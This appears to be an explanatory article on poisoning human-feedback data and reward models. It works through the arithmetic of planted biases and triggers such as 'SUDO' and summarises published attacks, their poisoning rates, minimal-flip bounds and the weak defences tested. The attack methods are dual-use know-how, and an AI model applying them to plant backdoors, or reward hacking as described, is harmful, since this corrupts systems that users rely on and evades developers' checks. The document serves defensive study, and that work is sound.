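# Poisoned reward models and how their errors reach trained language models

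## How a reward model is trained, used and corrupted

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people would like the response. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because a language model in training produces far more text than people could read and grade. People judge a sample of responses, and the reward model learns from their choices how to score new ones. The language model then learns by trial and error to write responses that score well. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

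If somebody falsifies a few of the judgements used to train a reward model, it can learn to give high scores to answers simply because they are long or mention a brand name, or to harmful answers whenever the prompt contains a secret word. A language model trained to get high scores from that reward model may learn the same preference.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard pipeline into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) treat the collection of human feedback as a separate stage. Their division is more useful for anyone concerned with false data, because most of it would enter at that stage.

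The pipeline starts from a pretrained language model, which can continue a text but is bad at holding a conversation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses. They then usually use the fine-tuned model as the starting point for reinforcement learning and keep a frozen copy, called the reference model, to limit how far the later training moves the model from that starting point.

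The fine-tuned model then writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response are recorded together. People are asked to compare responses rather than mark them out of ten because they use such scales differently. *What is a reward model in AI?*, an explainer from Naru News, notes that one person may give an answer six points and another nine, though both would choose it over the same rival. However, a comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen response was.

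Even honest labels are noisy. Naru News reports that in OpenAI's 2022 study of InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model built with this pipeline, two hired raters chose the same response only about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted people's choices about 70% of the time. A second rater would therefore dispute many labels in an honest dataset, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a label is dishonest.

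The third stage fits the reward model to the comparisons, and the fourth optimises the language model against it. From then on, the language model is usually called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions (here, the words). Developers seldom run these stages only once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so false comparisons can enter at any round. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several kinds of training used after pretraining. Another is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

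### Fitting the score

Comparisons have no scores in them, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y1 to response y2, given prompt x, at

p(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

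loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives one response 2.5 and the other 0.5. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that people will pick the first response 88% of the time. If the label agrees, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If someone has reversed the label, the loss is about 2.13. The gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded pick. That value is 0.12 for the true label, which widens the gap, and 0.88 for the reversed label, which narrows it. The gradient from a false label that contradicts what the model has learned is therefore about seven times as large as the gradient from a true label that confirms it. The net effect over a whole dataset depends on the poisoning rate and on which pairs the attacker picks.

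Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt, while leaving the scores for other prompts unchanged, therefore changes neither the probability nor the loss. This means the comparisons don't show whether a response that scores 7 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 3 on another, and an auditor who averages raw scores over different prompts may be measuring an arbitrary offset. The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing different responses to the same prompt.

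### How training uses the score

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm of early RLHF. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO makes the words of the response more probable if the score is above the estimate and less probable if it is below. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability very far in one update, which is why the method is called "proximal".

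Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided in the standard form by the group's standard deviation. If three of four responses score 1.0 and the fourth, which names a certain brand, scores 1.1, the branded response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. The advantages would be the same if the branded response scored 2.0. A small distortion in the reward can therefore affect the advantages as much as a large one when the responses differ in little else. In practice, other differences in quality widen the spread of scores, so the distortion has less effect.

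Best-of-N is an even simpler method. The reward model scores N sampled responses, and the top one is either shown to the user or used as new fine-tuning data. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used it for fine-tuning, with three rounds of sampling 32 responses per prompt and training the policy on the top-scoring ones. Because only the top response is kept, a bonus for some feature has no effect unless it changes which response ranks first.

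All three methods can reinforce only what the policy writes. If none of its responses to a prompt name the brand, the reward model's bias toward the brand does not affect their scores.

Left to itself, a policy under this kind of pressure can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual brake is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Instead of the bare score, the policy maximises the average of

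r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref the probability under the reference model, and β the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference model costs 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. Any feature worth more than that can still pay its way. The balance point between reward and penalty has an exact formula, and β is one of the main settings that decide how much of a planted preference gets through. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common in training for reasoning, so a defender can't assume that the brake is on.

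Developers can also skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). A response therefore scores higher the more likely the policy makes it relative to the reference model. Training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports results as good as or better than those of existing RLHF methods, including PPO.

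DPO has no standalone reward model for an auditor to test. Even so, false comparisons do not necessarily pass straight into the policy's behaviour. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs in a DPO run carried a planted preference for hostile remarks about AI on prompts related to the subject. The models learned the preference, but it carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO's loss depends on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. If the chosen response becomes half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls, even though the policy now writes both less often.

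### Poisoning and its vocabulary

Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of comparisons that the attacker added or altered. An attacker can swap the chosen and rejected labels on existing comparisons or write new ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues wrote new ones, using a language model to produce fluent replies that mentioned a company or a group of people favourably or unfavourably. For their larger dataset, they added 3,500 comparisons to 349,000, a rate of about 1%.

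The target trait is the property that the corrupted reward favours. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack, it was praise or criticism of, for example, Coca Cola or Pfizer. The reward uplift is the extra score that a response gets for having the trait, all else equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an uplift of one point multiplies the response's odds of winning a comparison by e (about 2.7), so a response that would otherwise win 50% of the time wins 73% of the time.

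Some attacks shift the reward on all prompts. Others plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, such as a word, phrase or style. Rando and Tramèr added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful response was marked as better. They wanted a reward model that ranks responses correctly on ordinary prompts and in reverse when the word is present. The trigger need not be a fixed string. *GREAT* (2025) studies triggers that share an emotional tone, including wordings absent from the poisoned data.

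The trigger is part of the prompt, and raw scores on two different prompts aren't comparable. The useful measure is therefore how much adding the trigger changes the difference between two responses' scores. A trigger that lowers every score by two points may be harmless, because the difference stays the same, but one that reverses the order of the two responses is harmful.

Clean accuracy is the share of unpoisoned test comparisons that a reward model orders correctly. Developers normally check it, but it is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor, because ordinary test sets don't contain the trigger that activates it. Rando and Tramèr's reward models kept their clean accuracy even with 10% of the training data poisoned.

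Reward models also have flaws that nobody planted. They often give higher scores to longer answers and to answers that agree with the user, because the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer such answers. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits such a flaw. Naru News describes a 2020 experiment on summaries in which the reward model's score kept rising throughout training, while quality as judged by human readers rose at first and then fell.

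Baumgärtner and colleagues distinguish poisoning from accidental flaws by intent, since in poisoning an adversary plants the shortcut. PPO optimises for a planted bonus exactly as it does for an accidental one, but the planted one can be harder to detect. Accidental flaws tend to show on everyday prompts, where routine evaluation has some chance of catching them, whereas an attacker can choose a trait that nobody is testing for and hide it behind a trigger. It can also be hard to tell whether a flaw was planted. A reward model that overrates long answers may have learned from tampered data or from ordinary people who like long answers, and its scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

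### Who could alter the comparisons

An annotator could poison the data most directly. In the harmlessness data that Anthropic collected for its 2022 work on RLHF, one person both chose each prompt and ranked the two responses. Rando and Tramèr's attack requires only this access, and they suggest giving the two jobs to different people. Developers also often get annotations through outside vendors, and some comparisons come from users of the finished product, whom the developer cannot vet.

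A contributor to a public dataset has less control, since somebody else decides how to use the data, but may reach many developers at once. Labels can also be corrupted before the dataset is assembled. The larger dataset in *Best-of-Venom* takes its labels from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit, so the site's operator, or anyone with enough accounts, could change labels without touching the dataset. Where an AI judge replaces human raters, whoever supplies the judge could also influence the labels.

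Someone who publishes a ready-made reward model can corrupt it without tampering with the comparison data. Many developers download a reward model as a file of weights instead of training their own, and they may be unable to check which data it was trained on or whether someone edited the weights afterwards.

Poisoning can change the reward model without changing the policy trained with it, so both need to be checked in each of these cases. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison only 0.5% of the comparisons to cut their reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, but they had to mislabel around 5% to get the backdoor into the policy. The attacker in their set-up chooses prompts and labels but does not control what the policy writes during reinforcement learning, and the backdoor can reach the policy only if prompts with the trigger also appear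 in that phase. Baumgärtner and colleagues, whose attack had no trigger, found that the planted trait became more common with further rounds of best-of-N, and in most of their experiments a single round was enough to double its frequency.

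## Working out what poisoned comparisons do to the learned reward

The reward model learned Rando and Tramèr's backdoor even though there were 199 honest comparisons for every false one, because almost none of the honest ones involved the secret word. How far a given number of false comparisons shifts the score depends on how many other comparisons involve the same feature, and in simple cases this shift can be calculated by hand.

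### Counting the comparisons that matter

Suppose that the two responses in a pair differ in only one respect: one names a certain brand and the other does not. Let w be the number of points that the reward model adds for the brand. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the branded response wins with probability σ(w). If it won n₊ of the recorded comparisons and lost n₋, the total training loss is

L(w) = −n₊ log σ(w) − n₋ log σ(−w).

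Every win pushes w up in proportion to 1 − σ(w), and every defeat pushes it down in proportion to σ(w). The pushes balance when n₊(1 − σ(w)) = n₋σ(w), so σ(w) = n₊/(n₊ + n₋) and

w = log(n₊/n₋).

This weight is the reward uplift. Its formula uses only the comparisons in which exactly one response names the brand, so adding other comparisons does not change it.

Suppose an attacker makes the branded response win in 200 of a dataset's 40,000 comparisons (0.5%). If 400 clean comparisons also involve the brand and split evenly, the brand has 400 wins and 200 defeats, and its weight is log(400/200), or 0.69. Without the poison it would be log(200/200), or zero. The weight depends on the poisoned share of the pairs where the feature differs, which here is 200 in 600, or a third. The table below keeps the 200 false comparisons and the total of 40,000 fixed and varies only the number of clean comparisons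 that involve the brand.

| Clean comparisons involving the brand (split evenly) | Fitted weight | Predicted win rate of the branded response |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 400 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 40 | 2.40 | 92% |
| 0 | no finite value | approaches 100% |

In the last row nothing opposes the false comparisons. Each training step raises the weight a little further, so its final value depends on when training stops and on regularisation (any penalty for large weights). With a penalty of w²/2 added to the total loss, 200 unopposed comparisons produce a weight of about 3.9, and a tenth as many still produce more than half of that, about 2.1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) describe the limiting case in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. In that case, the clean data leave the loss flat, and a constant push from false labels moves the parameters the same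 distance at every step for as long as training runs.

Real responses differ in many ways at once, which can help the attacker. Suppose that in each of the 200 false comparisons, the branded response scores 2 points lower on everything except the brand, and that the rest of the dataset has already fixed the weights of those other qualities. Fitting the branded responses' wins then requires a larger weight on the brand to offset the deficit. With the same 400 clean comparisons as before, the fitted weight rises from 0.69 to about 1.5.

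### Random errors and directed ones

Honest mistakes make far more than 0.5% of a dataset's labels false. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimated error rates of roughly 15% to 42% for open preference datasets, and the highest estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) is close to 50%. Reward models can still learn from such data, as long as the errors don't all push the reward in the same direction.

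If people prefer a feature with probability p, and a share ε of the labels flips at random, the recorded preference is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

When 5% of comparison labels are flipped at random, the reward model learns a true 80% preference as 77%. The fitted weight, which is the log-odds, falls from 1.39 to 1.21, but the order of preference stays the same. A feature that wins half the time still does so after the flips. Random errors shrink the weights but do not reverse any or create new ones, as long as the flip rate is below 50%.

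An attacker can do much more with the same 5%, which is 2,000 of the 40,000 labels. Suppose the feature differs in 4,000 comparisons, and people prefer the response with more of it in 3,200 of them. If the attacker flips 2,000 of those 3,200 labels, only 1,200 labels still favour the feature and 2,800 go against it. The weight becomes −0.85, so the reward model penalises a feature that people like.

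Experiments with random errors agree fairly well with the arithmetic. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average gap between the chosen and rejected scores required swapping about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), 25% random label noise lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 84.3% to 80.4%.

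Neural networks depart from the arithmetic in one way. When half the labels are swapped, the comparisons carry no information and every weight should be zero, yet the scores of Wu's models still rose with response length (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.16 with clean labels). A network seems to rely on surface features when the comparisons give it nothing to learn.

Which comparisons are swapped also matters. When Wu swapped the closest 30%, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, almost as many as after a random swap of half the dataset. Swapping the clearest 30% reversed only 23%. Wu measured damage to the whole ranking, whereas the calculation in which a two-point deficit made false comparisons more effective concerned a bonus for one feature, so the two results need not conflict.

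Yang and colleagues compared random and directed flips in the same set-up. They flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, a rate they call a severe stress test, and measured how far the resulting DPO policy diverged from one trained on the clean labels. The KL divergence was 0.041 with random flips, 0.155 when the flips fell on the pairs whose responses differed most, and 0.289 when an algorithm chose the flips to steer the policy toward a particular target.

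They also tried a standard correction for random noise, which cut the divergence to 0.010 under random flips but raised it to 1.079 under targeted ones. The correction assumes that noise has weakened every preference by the same proportion, so it scales them all back up. With an assumed flip rate of 30%, it turns the brand's planted win rate of 67% into 92%. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar failure: Dr. DPO, which is designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO when at least 20% of the labels were flipped in a pattern that favoured shorter responses. Developers therefore can't rely on a noise-robust loss to protect against poisoning.

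### What a trigger has to change

A hidden trigger sits in the prompt, and both responses in a comparison share the prompt. Let t(x) be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let f(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. A simple reward with room for a backdoor is

r(x, y) = a·t(x) + w·f(y) + c·t(x)·f(y).

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt leaves

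r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = (w + c·t(x)) · (f(y1) − f(y2)).

The term a·t(x) cancels, as does any offset that depends only on the prompt. The trigger can therefore act only through c, by changing how much harmfulness counts. A reward model built on a language model can contain a backdoor because it processes the prompt and response together, whereas a scorer that added separate scores for the prompt and the response could not.

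The same cancellation applies to the policy. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, note that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaling cancels any bonus that is the same for every response to the prompt.

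The log-ratio now applies separately to prompts with and without the trigger. Suppose harmful responses win 20% of clean comparisons, so that w is −1.39. Suppose also that the trigger appears in 200 poisoned prompts and no honest ones, and that the harmful response wins every poisoned comparison. No comparison then pushes c down, and with the same kind of penalty as before, it reaches about 5.0. Harmful responses trail by 1.4 points on ordinary prompts and lead by about 3.7 when the trigger is present. The clean comparisons still determine w, so clean accuracy hardly changes. Measured backdoors are messier, but they depend on the same interaction between prompt and response.

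### Flipping, adding and selecting

Flipping a label raises the learned weight more than injecting a new comparison does, because a flip removes a defeat as well as adding a win. In the earlier example, 400 clean comparisons split evenly over the brand. If an attacker flips 100 defeats, the record becomes 300 wins to 100 defeats and the weight is 1.10. If the attacker injects 100 wins instead, the record becomes 300 to 200 and the weight is 0.41.

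Flipping labels is stronger, but it requires comparisons that already contain the feature. There may be none for an obscure brand or an invented trigger word, in which case someone has to write them, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did. An annotator who chooses the prompts as well as the labels can both flip existing comparisons and add new ones.

An attacker can also poison the comparisons without adding any false labels. Deleting 100 of the brand's defeats leaves 200 wins to 100 defeats and produces a weight of 0.69, the same as injecting 200 false wins.

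Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a subtler way to do this, called Logit-Linear Selection. A language model, the teacher, scores each existing comparison twice, once with an instruction to show some trait and once without. The method keeps the comparisons for which the instruction most increases the teacher's preference for the chosen response. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small teacher model selected 25,000 of 740,000 ordinary comparisons this way. Training with DPO on the selection made several different models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random subset did, even though such selections appear unrelated to the trait.

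Relabelling a sample might reveal flipped labels, but not whether someone selected the comparisons to skew the reward, because a second annotator would agree with the labels. To detect selection, a defender would need to compare the dataset with the larger one it came from.

### Wu and colleagues' attacks on four kinds of reward model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of label flipping in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. Their attacker tries to make the reward model promote or demote one target option, and can flip a limited number of labels but cannot alter the options that people compared. To make the task hard, they promoted the option that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest. The attack succeeds if a promoted target outranks the other options or a demoted target falls below them.

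They tried two families of attack. Gradient-based attacks estimate how each label affects the trained model and flip the most influential labels. Rank-by-distance attacks simply find comparisons whose losing option resembles the target and flip them so that option wins. Rank-by-distance attacks often did as well or better, and were the only ones they could run on a reward model built from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

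That reward model was also the easiest to corrupt. It was trained on 30,000 judgements of which response was less harmful, and after the attacker flipped 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 comparisons, it ranked the target as the attacker wished 100% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which reuses a limited set of prompts and responses and so contains many near-copies of the target. If an attacker controls most of the comparisons involving those near-copies, few honest labels remain to offset the attacker's in the log-ratio. After RLHF with 1% of labels flipped, the policy gave a randomly chosen target response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack. These language-model figures come from a single run.

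On other datasets, attackers had to flip more comparisons to succeed. Flipping 5% was enough for the attack to succeed every time against a neural reward model trained on Amazon product reviews. In simulated robot control, flipping 10% let promotion attacks succeed about 90% of the time for a hopping robot, but only a little over half the time for an arm and a walker. In Atari games, the best attacks succeeded nearly 50% of the time with 5% flipped. No single poisoning rate is therefore safe or unsafe across datasets.

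Wu and colleagues then tried defences designed for ordinary classification. One removes statistical outliers, another removes the comparisons with the highest loss after a first round of training, and a third, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels for privacy and corrects for it afterwards. None made a significant difference to the language-model attack, even when only 0.3% of labels were flipped. ALIBI did best elsewhere. On the Amazon data with 10% of labels flipped, it cut how often promotion attacks succeeded from 100% to about 60%.

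Removing high-loss comparisons works badly, probably because the false comparisons have low loss. When nothing opposes a planted weight of 3.9, each false comparison has a loss of only about 0.02. An honest label from the minority side of an 80% preference has a loss of 1.6, so the filter would discard it first.

Wu and colleagues' suggestions about how to collect data are more promising. They recommend using many annotators, giving each a small share, and taking a majority vote on every comparison. The annotations in their safety dataset came from a collection of about 330,000 question-answer pairs labelled by only 70 people, so four dishonest annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of the collection.

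### The fewest flips that suffice

Two analyses from 2026 are about how few flips an attacker needs. Kusaka and colleagues study a reward model that computes n fixed features of a response and learns a weight for each. At the best fit, the labels affect the weights only through n totals, one per feature. In the brand example there is a single total, the number of wins. Two sets of flips that change the totals by the same amounts therefore produce the same reward model, so the attacker can choose the smaller set.

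Let d be the list of label changes in some existing attack, and let the columns of a matrix Φ hold the feature differences for all N comparisons. The attacker looks for the list of changes z with the smallest total size that satisfies Φz = Φd and keeps every label between 0 and 1. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The total size of the solution is never larger than that of d.

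To get a lower bound, Kusaka and colleagues keep only the part of d that affects the features, its projection onto the rows of Φ. They divide the sum of its squared entries by its largest entry in absolute value. In their synthetic tests, the smallest attack lay between this bound and the sum of the absolute entries, which was three to four times the lower bound. The bounds treat each label as a probability that the attacker can adjust freely. Real labels are usually all or nothing, so the attacker has to round, which makes the attack less exact.

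An attack can flip more labels than it needs to when there are many more comparisons than features. Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make responses longer. Their method removed 8% to 13% of the flips on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. It removed none on a dataset of 3,820, where the number of comparisons was about equal to the number of features or below it. The larger reductions weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, the original attack made the responses of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, 55% longer, but with 30% fewer flips it made them only 27% longer. The theory shows that counting a known attack's flips can overstate the minimum needed, but the reduction in these experiments was modest.

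Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study the same problem for DPO with fixed features. They start from the fact that, for any pair, the sizes of the push from the true label and the opposite push from the reversed one (0.12 and 0.88 in the earlier example) add up to 1, whatever the model currently predicts. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, the difference between the two responses' features times β. A similar rule holds for linear reward models. The attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors together cancel g, the gradient of the clean loss at the policy the attacker wants.

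Since no feature vector is longer than 1, no flip can contribute more than 2β. An exact attack therefore needs at least

|g| / (2β)

flips, where |g| is the length of g. Yang and colleagues also derive certificates that rule out every attack with K flips. In one, success is impossible if |g| exceeds √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of flip vectors (the most it can stretch any vector), plus whatever error the attacker tolerates. If the test fails, an attack may or may not exist.

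Because g adds up contributions from every clean comparison, it usually grows with the dataset. An attacker who wants a policy that conflicts with most of the clean data must therefore falsify a roughly constant share of the dataset, and Yang and colleagues cite a similar result for injected comparisons. Small attacks can still succeed when the clean comparisons never involve the brand, because those comparisons then contribute nothing to g in that direction and the bound falls almost to zero. The experiments on real preferences used at most 401 comparisons and a set of flips known in advance to work, so they test the mathematics but don't show how much of a full dataset an attacker would have to falsify.

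### Where the linear picture fails

All of these formulas assume that the features stay fixed while the weights change. A large network adjusts its features during training, so the effect of a flipped label on the weights depends on the network's current state, and the comparisons with the most influence at the start may not have the most later. The loss also no longer has a single best solution. Kusaka and colleagues point out that several reward models may fit the poisoned labels equally well, and that which one training produces depends on the starting point and the training algorithm.

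A larger reward model isn't necessarily harder to poison. On the Amazon data, Wu and colleagues needed to flip 10% of labels to get complete success against a linear model, but only 5% against a neural network. Kusaka and colleagues prove that a richer set of features can only make a given target reward harder to reach, but their proof assumes the features are fixed. A network that learns its own features may be able to build one for the target.

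It is also hard to define when a feature occurs "nowhere else". A network may represent an obscure brand much as it represents familiar ones. Clean comparisons about other brands could then keep the planted weight small, or the bonus could spread to those brands. The network might instead memorise the 200 poisoned responses and learn nothing general about the brand. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns. With memorisation, the uplift measured on the training data would be large, but new responses would not receive it.

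The linear analysis still has some predictive value for large models. The attacks that Kusaka and colleagues derived for fixed features, which flip fewer labels, still lengthened responses when the researchers trained whole models of up to 13 billion parameters with DPO. An auditor who has the comparisons can count wins and losses for each brand, phrase or style and start with those that have few comparisons and a lopsided record. The auditor still has to measure the size of the uplift on the trained reward model.

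## Recognising reward models that respond to a hidden trigger

Because a backdoored reward model orders responses to ordinary prompts about as well as a clean one, an auditor can see the planted behaviour only by scoring the same two responses twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the prompt with the trigger attached. Let y_safe be the response that honest annotators prefer and y_harm the one they reject. For Rando and Tramèr, a backdoor works if

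r(x, y_safe) > r(x, y_harm)

and

r(x + trigger, y_harm) > r(x + trigger, y_safe).

Real reward models make mistakes even without a trigger, so the two inequalities never hold for every pair. The auditor therefore compares accuracy over a whole test set with and without the trigger. An accuracy of 50% with the trigger would mean that the model ranks the responses no better than chance, and an accuracy well below 50% means that it tends to rank them in the wrong order. For example, a model with 74% accuracy drops to 26% if the trigger reverses every ordering.

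A single reversed pair is weak evidence of a backdoor, because unpoisoned reward models also reverse some pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) demonstrates this on two Skywork reward models with top results on RewardBench. The researchers flipped the order of some pairs by rewording the responses without changing their meaning, or by adding a sentence that called the worse response safe and the better one possibly harmful. The rewording required a new search for each pair, whereas a single backdoor trigger reverses pairs on unrelated subjects. The researchers also tested a reward model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned with data about harmlessness, and found that the trigger reversed some of its judgements about plain facts too. For a question about which US state produces the most peaches, the model scored "California" above "Georgia" without the trigger and below it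 with the trigger.

### From swapped labels to a reversed reward

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator using the about 42,500 training comparisons in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. They added "SUDO" to the prompts in a random subset of these comparisons and swapped the labels.

The researchers built the reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. After supervised fine-tuning, they added a final layer that outputs a score and trained the models on the poisoned comparisons. They then measured accuracy on about 2,200 test pairs, with and without the trigger.

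| Poisoning rate | 7B, plain prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, plain prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

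The first row is the control, a clean reward model for which the word "SUDO" is not a trigger. The drop from 75% to 44% mentioned earlier is the average of the two model sizes at 0.5%. The larger model was no safer than the smaller one.

If the trigger flips right and wrong orderings equally often, these figures imply that the 212 false comparisons at a rate of 0.5% reversed about 65% of the 7B model's orderings, and that a rate of 5% reversed about 95%. The simple formula with one weight for harmfulness predicted a complete reversal from 200 unopposed comparisons. A real network reverses fewer orderings, probably because it has to link the trigger to many different signs of harm.

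Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, so Rando and Tramèr also looked at the gap between the two scores. In a clean model, the gap with the trigger closely follows the gap without it. In a poisoned model, the pairs with the widest gaps in favour of the safe response tend to have the widest gaps in favour of the harmful one when the trigger is added. This negative correlation strengthens as the poisoning rate rises. An auditor with a candidate trigger can compute the correlation from a few hundred pairs, and it should reveal a partial reversal that accuracy alone might not show clearly.

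The attacker needs little skill to choose a trigger or the pairs to poison. Six other triggers also worked on the reward model, including a single dollar sign, five question marks and "BeHarmfulNow". Poisoning only the pairs with the clearest difference in harm had no consistent advantage over poisoning random pairs. It left the 7B model more accurate at a 0.5% poisoning rate (49.1% against 42.5%) and less accurate at 3% (29.0% against 38.2%).

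### From the reward to the policy

For the second stage, Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train 7B and 13B policies against the poisoned 7B reward models. They collected responses to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model. Before scoring, they deleted the trigger from the prompt, so that only the response could affect the result.

After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the backdoor appeared in both policies at a poisoning rate of 5%, and it was stronger at 10%. Backdooring a policy through PPO takes more poisoned data than backdooring the reward model, partly because the policy must write harmful responses before the reward can reinforce them. In one published sample, the prompt is a question about running over a person blocking the road, followed by "SUDO". The 13B policy replied "Sorry, what was that?" at a poisoning rate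 of 4% and answered yes at 5%.

Poisoning 5% of this dataset means altering over 2,000 comparisons, which Rando and Tramèr think may be impractical for an attacker. They found that 3% was enough if the model was trained for two epochs, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough if they poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic, murder, but that backdoor worked well on murder and poorly on other topics. A defender who tests a few random harmful prompts may therefore miss a backdoor aimed at one topic.

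At poisoning rates of 5% and above, the backdoor also worked on prompts and topics absent from the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce this effect, even at 10%. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the reinforcement learning stage makes the backdoor generalise. A developer who tested the model after fine-tuning but not after PPO would have missed it.

On plain prompts, the average harmlessness score stayed the same as poisoning increased, but these policies were poor chatbots. Even the unpoisoned ones answered several of the sample prompts with "Sorry, what?", and the policies poisoned at 10% answered some plain prompts with nothing but dots. Rewarding only harmlessness does little to discourage such replies. Rando and Tramèr tried adding a reward for helpfulness at a 3% poisoning rate, but this didn't change how far the backdoor spread.

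The 5% threshold depends on the training setup. The reward model and PPO used the same prompts, so the trigger appeared in the policy's prompts thousands of times during reinforcement learning. The threshold also depends on nobody checking the labels. Searching the data for harmful text would not replace this check, because honest annotators also write harmful prompts for a harmlessness dataset.

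The data were also collected in advance, from models other than the ones under attack. In a live project, annotators compare responses from the developer's own current model, and an attacker could adapt the prompts to it. Rando and Tramèr expect the attack might behave differently there, so their threshold is a poor guide to how much poisoned data a live pipeline can tolerate.

### A reward model from an untrusted supplier

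Some months earlier, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had shown for the first time, in *BadGPT*, that a backdoor can pass from a reward model to a language model. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a ready-made reward model along with the training code, and the victim uses both to fine-tune a language model.

Shi and colleagues trained a small reward model, DistilBERT, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 10% of the data, using the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger. On reviews without the trigger, the reward model was 92.5% accurate, compared with 92.7% without the attack. The trigger produced the attacker's result 97% of the time. They then used the reward model to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on reviews without the trigger fell by about one percentage point, to 92.6%, and the trigger worked 98% of the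 time.

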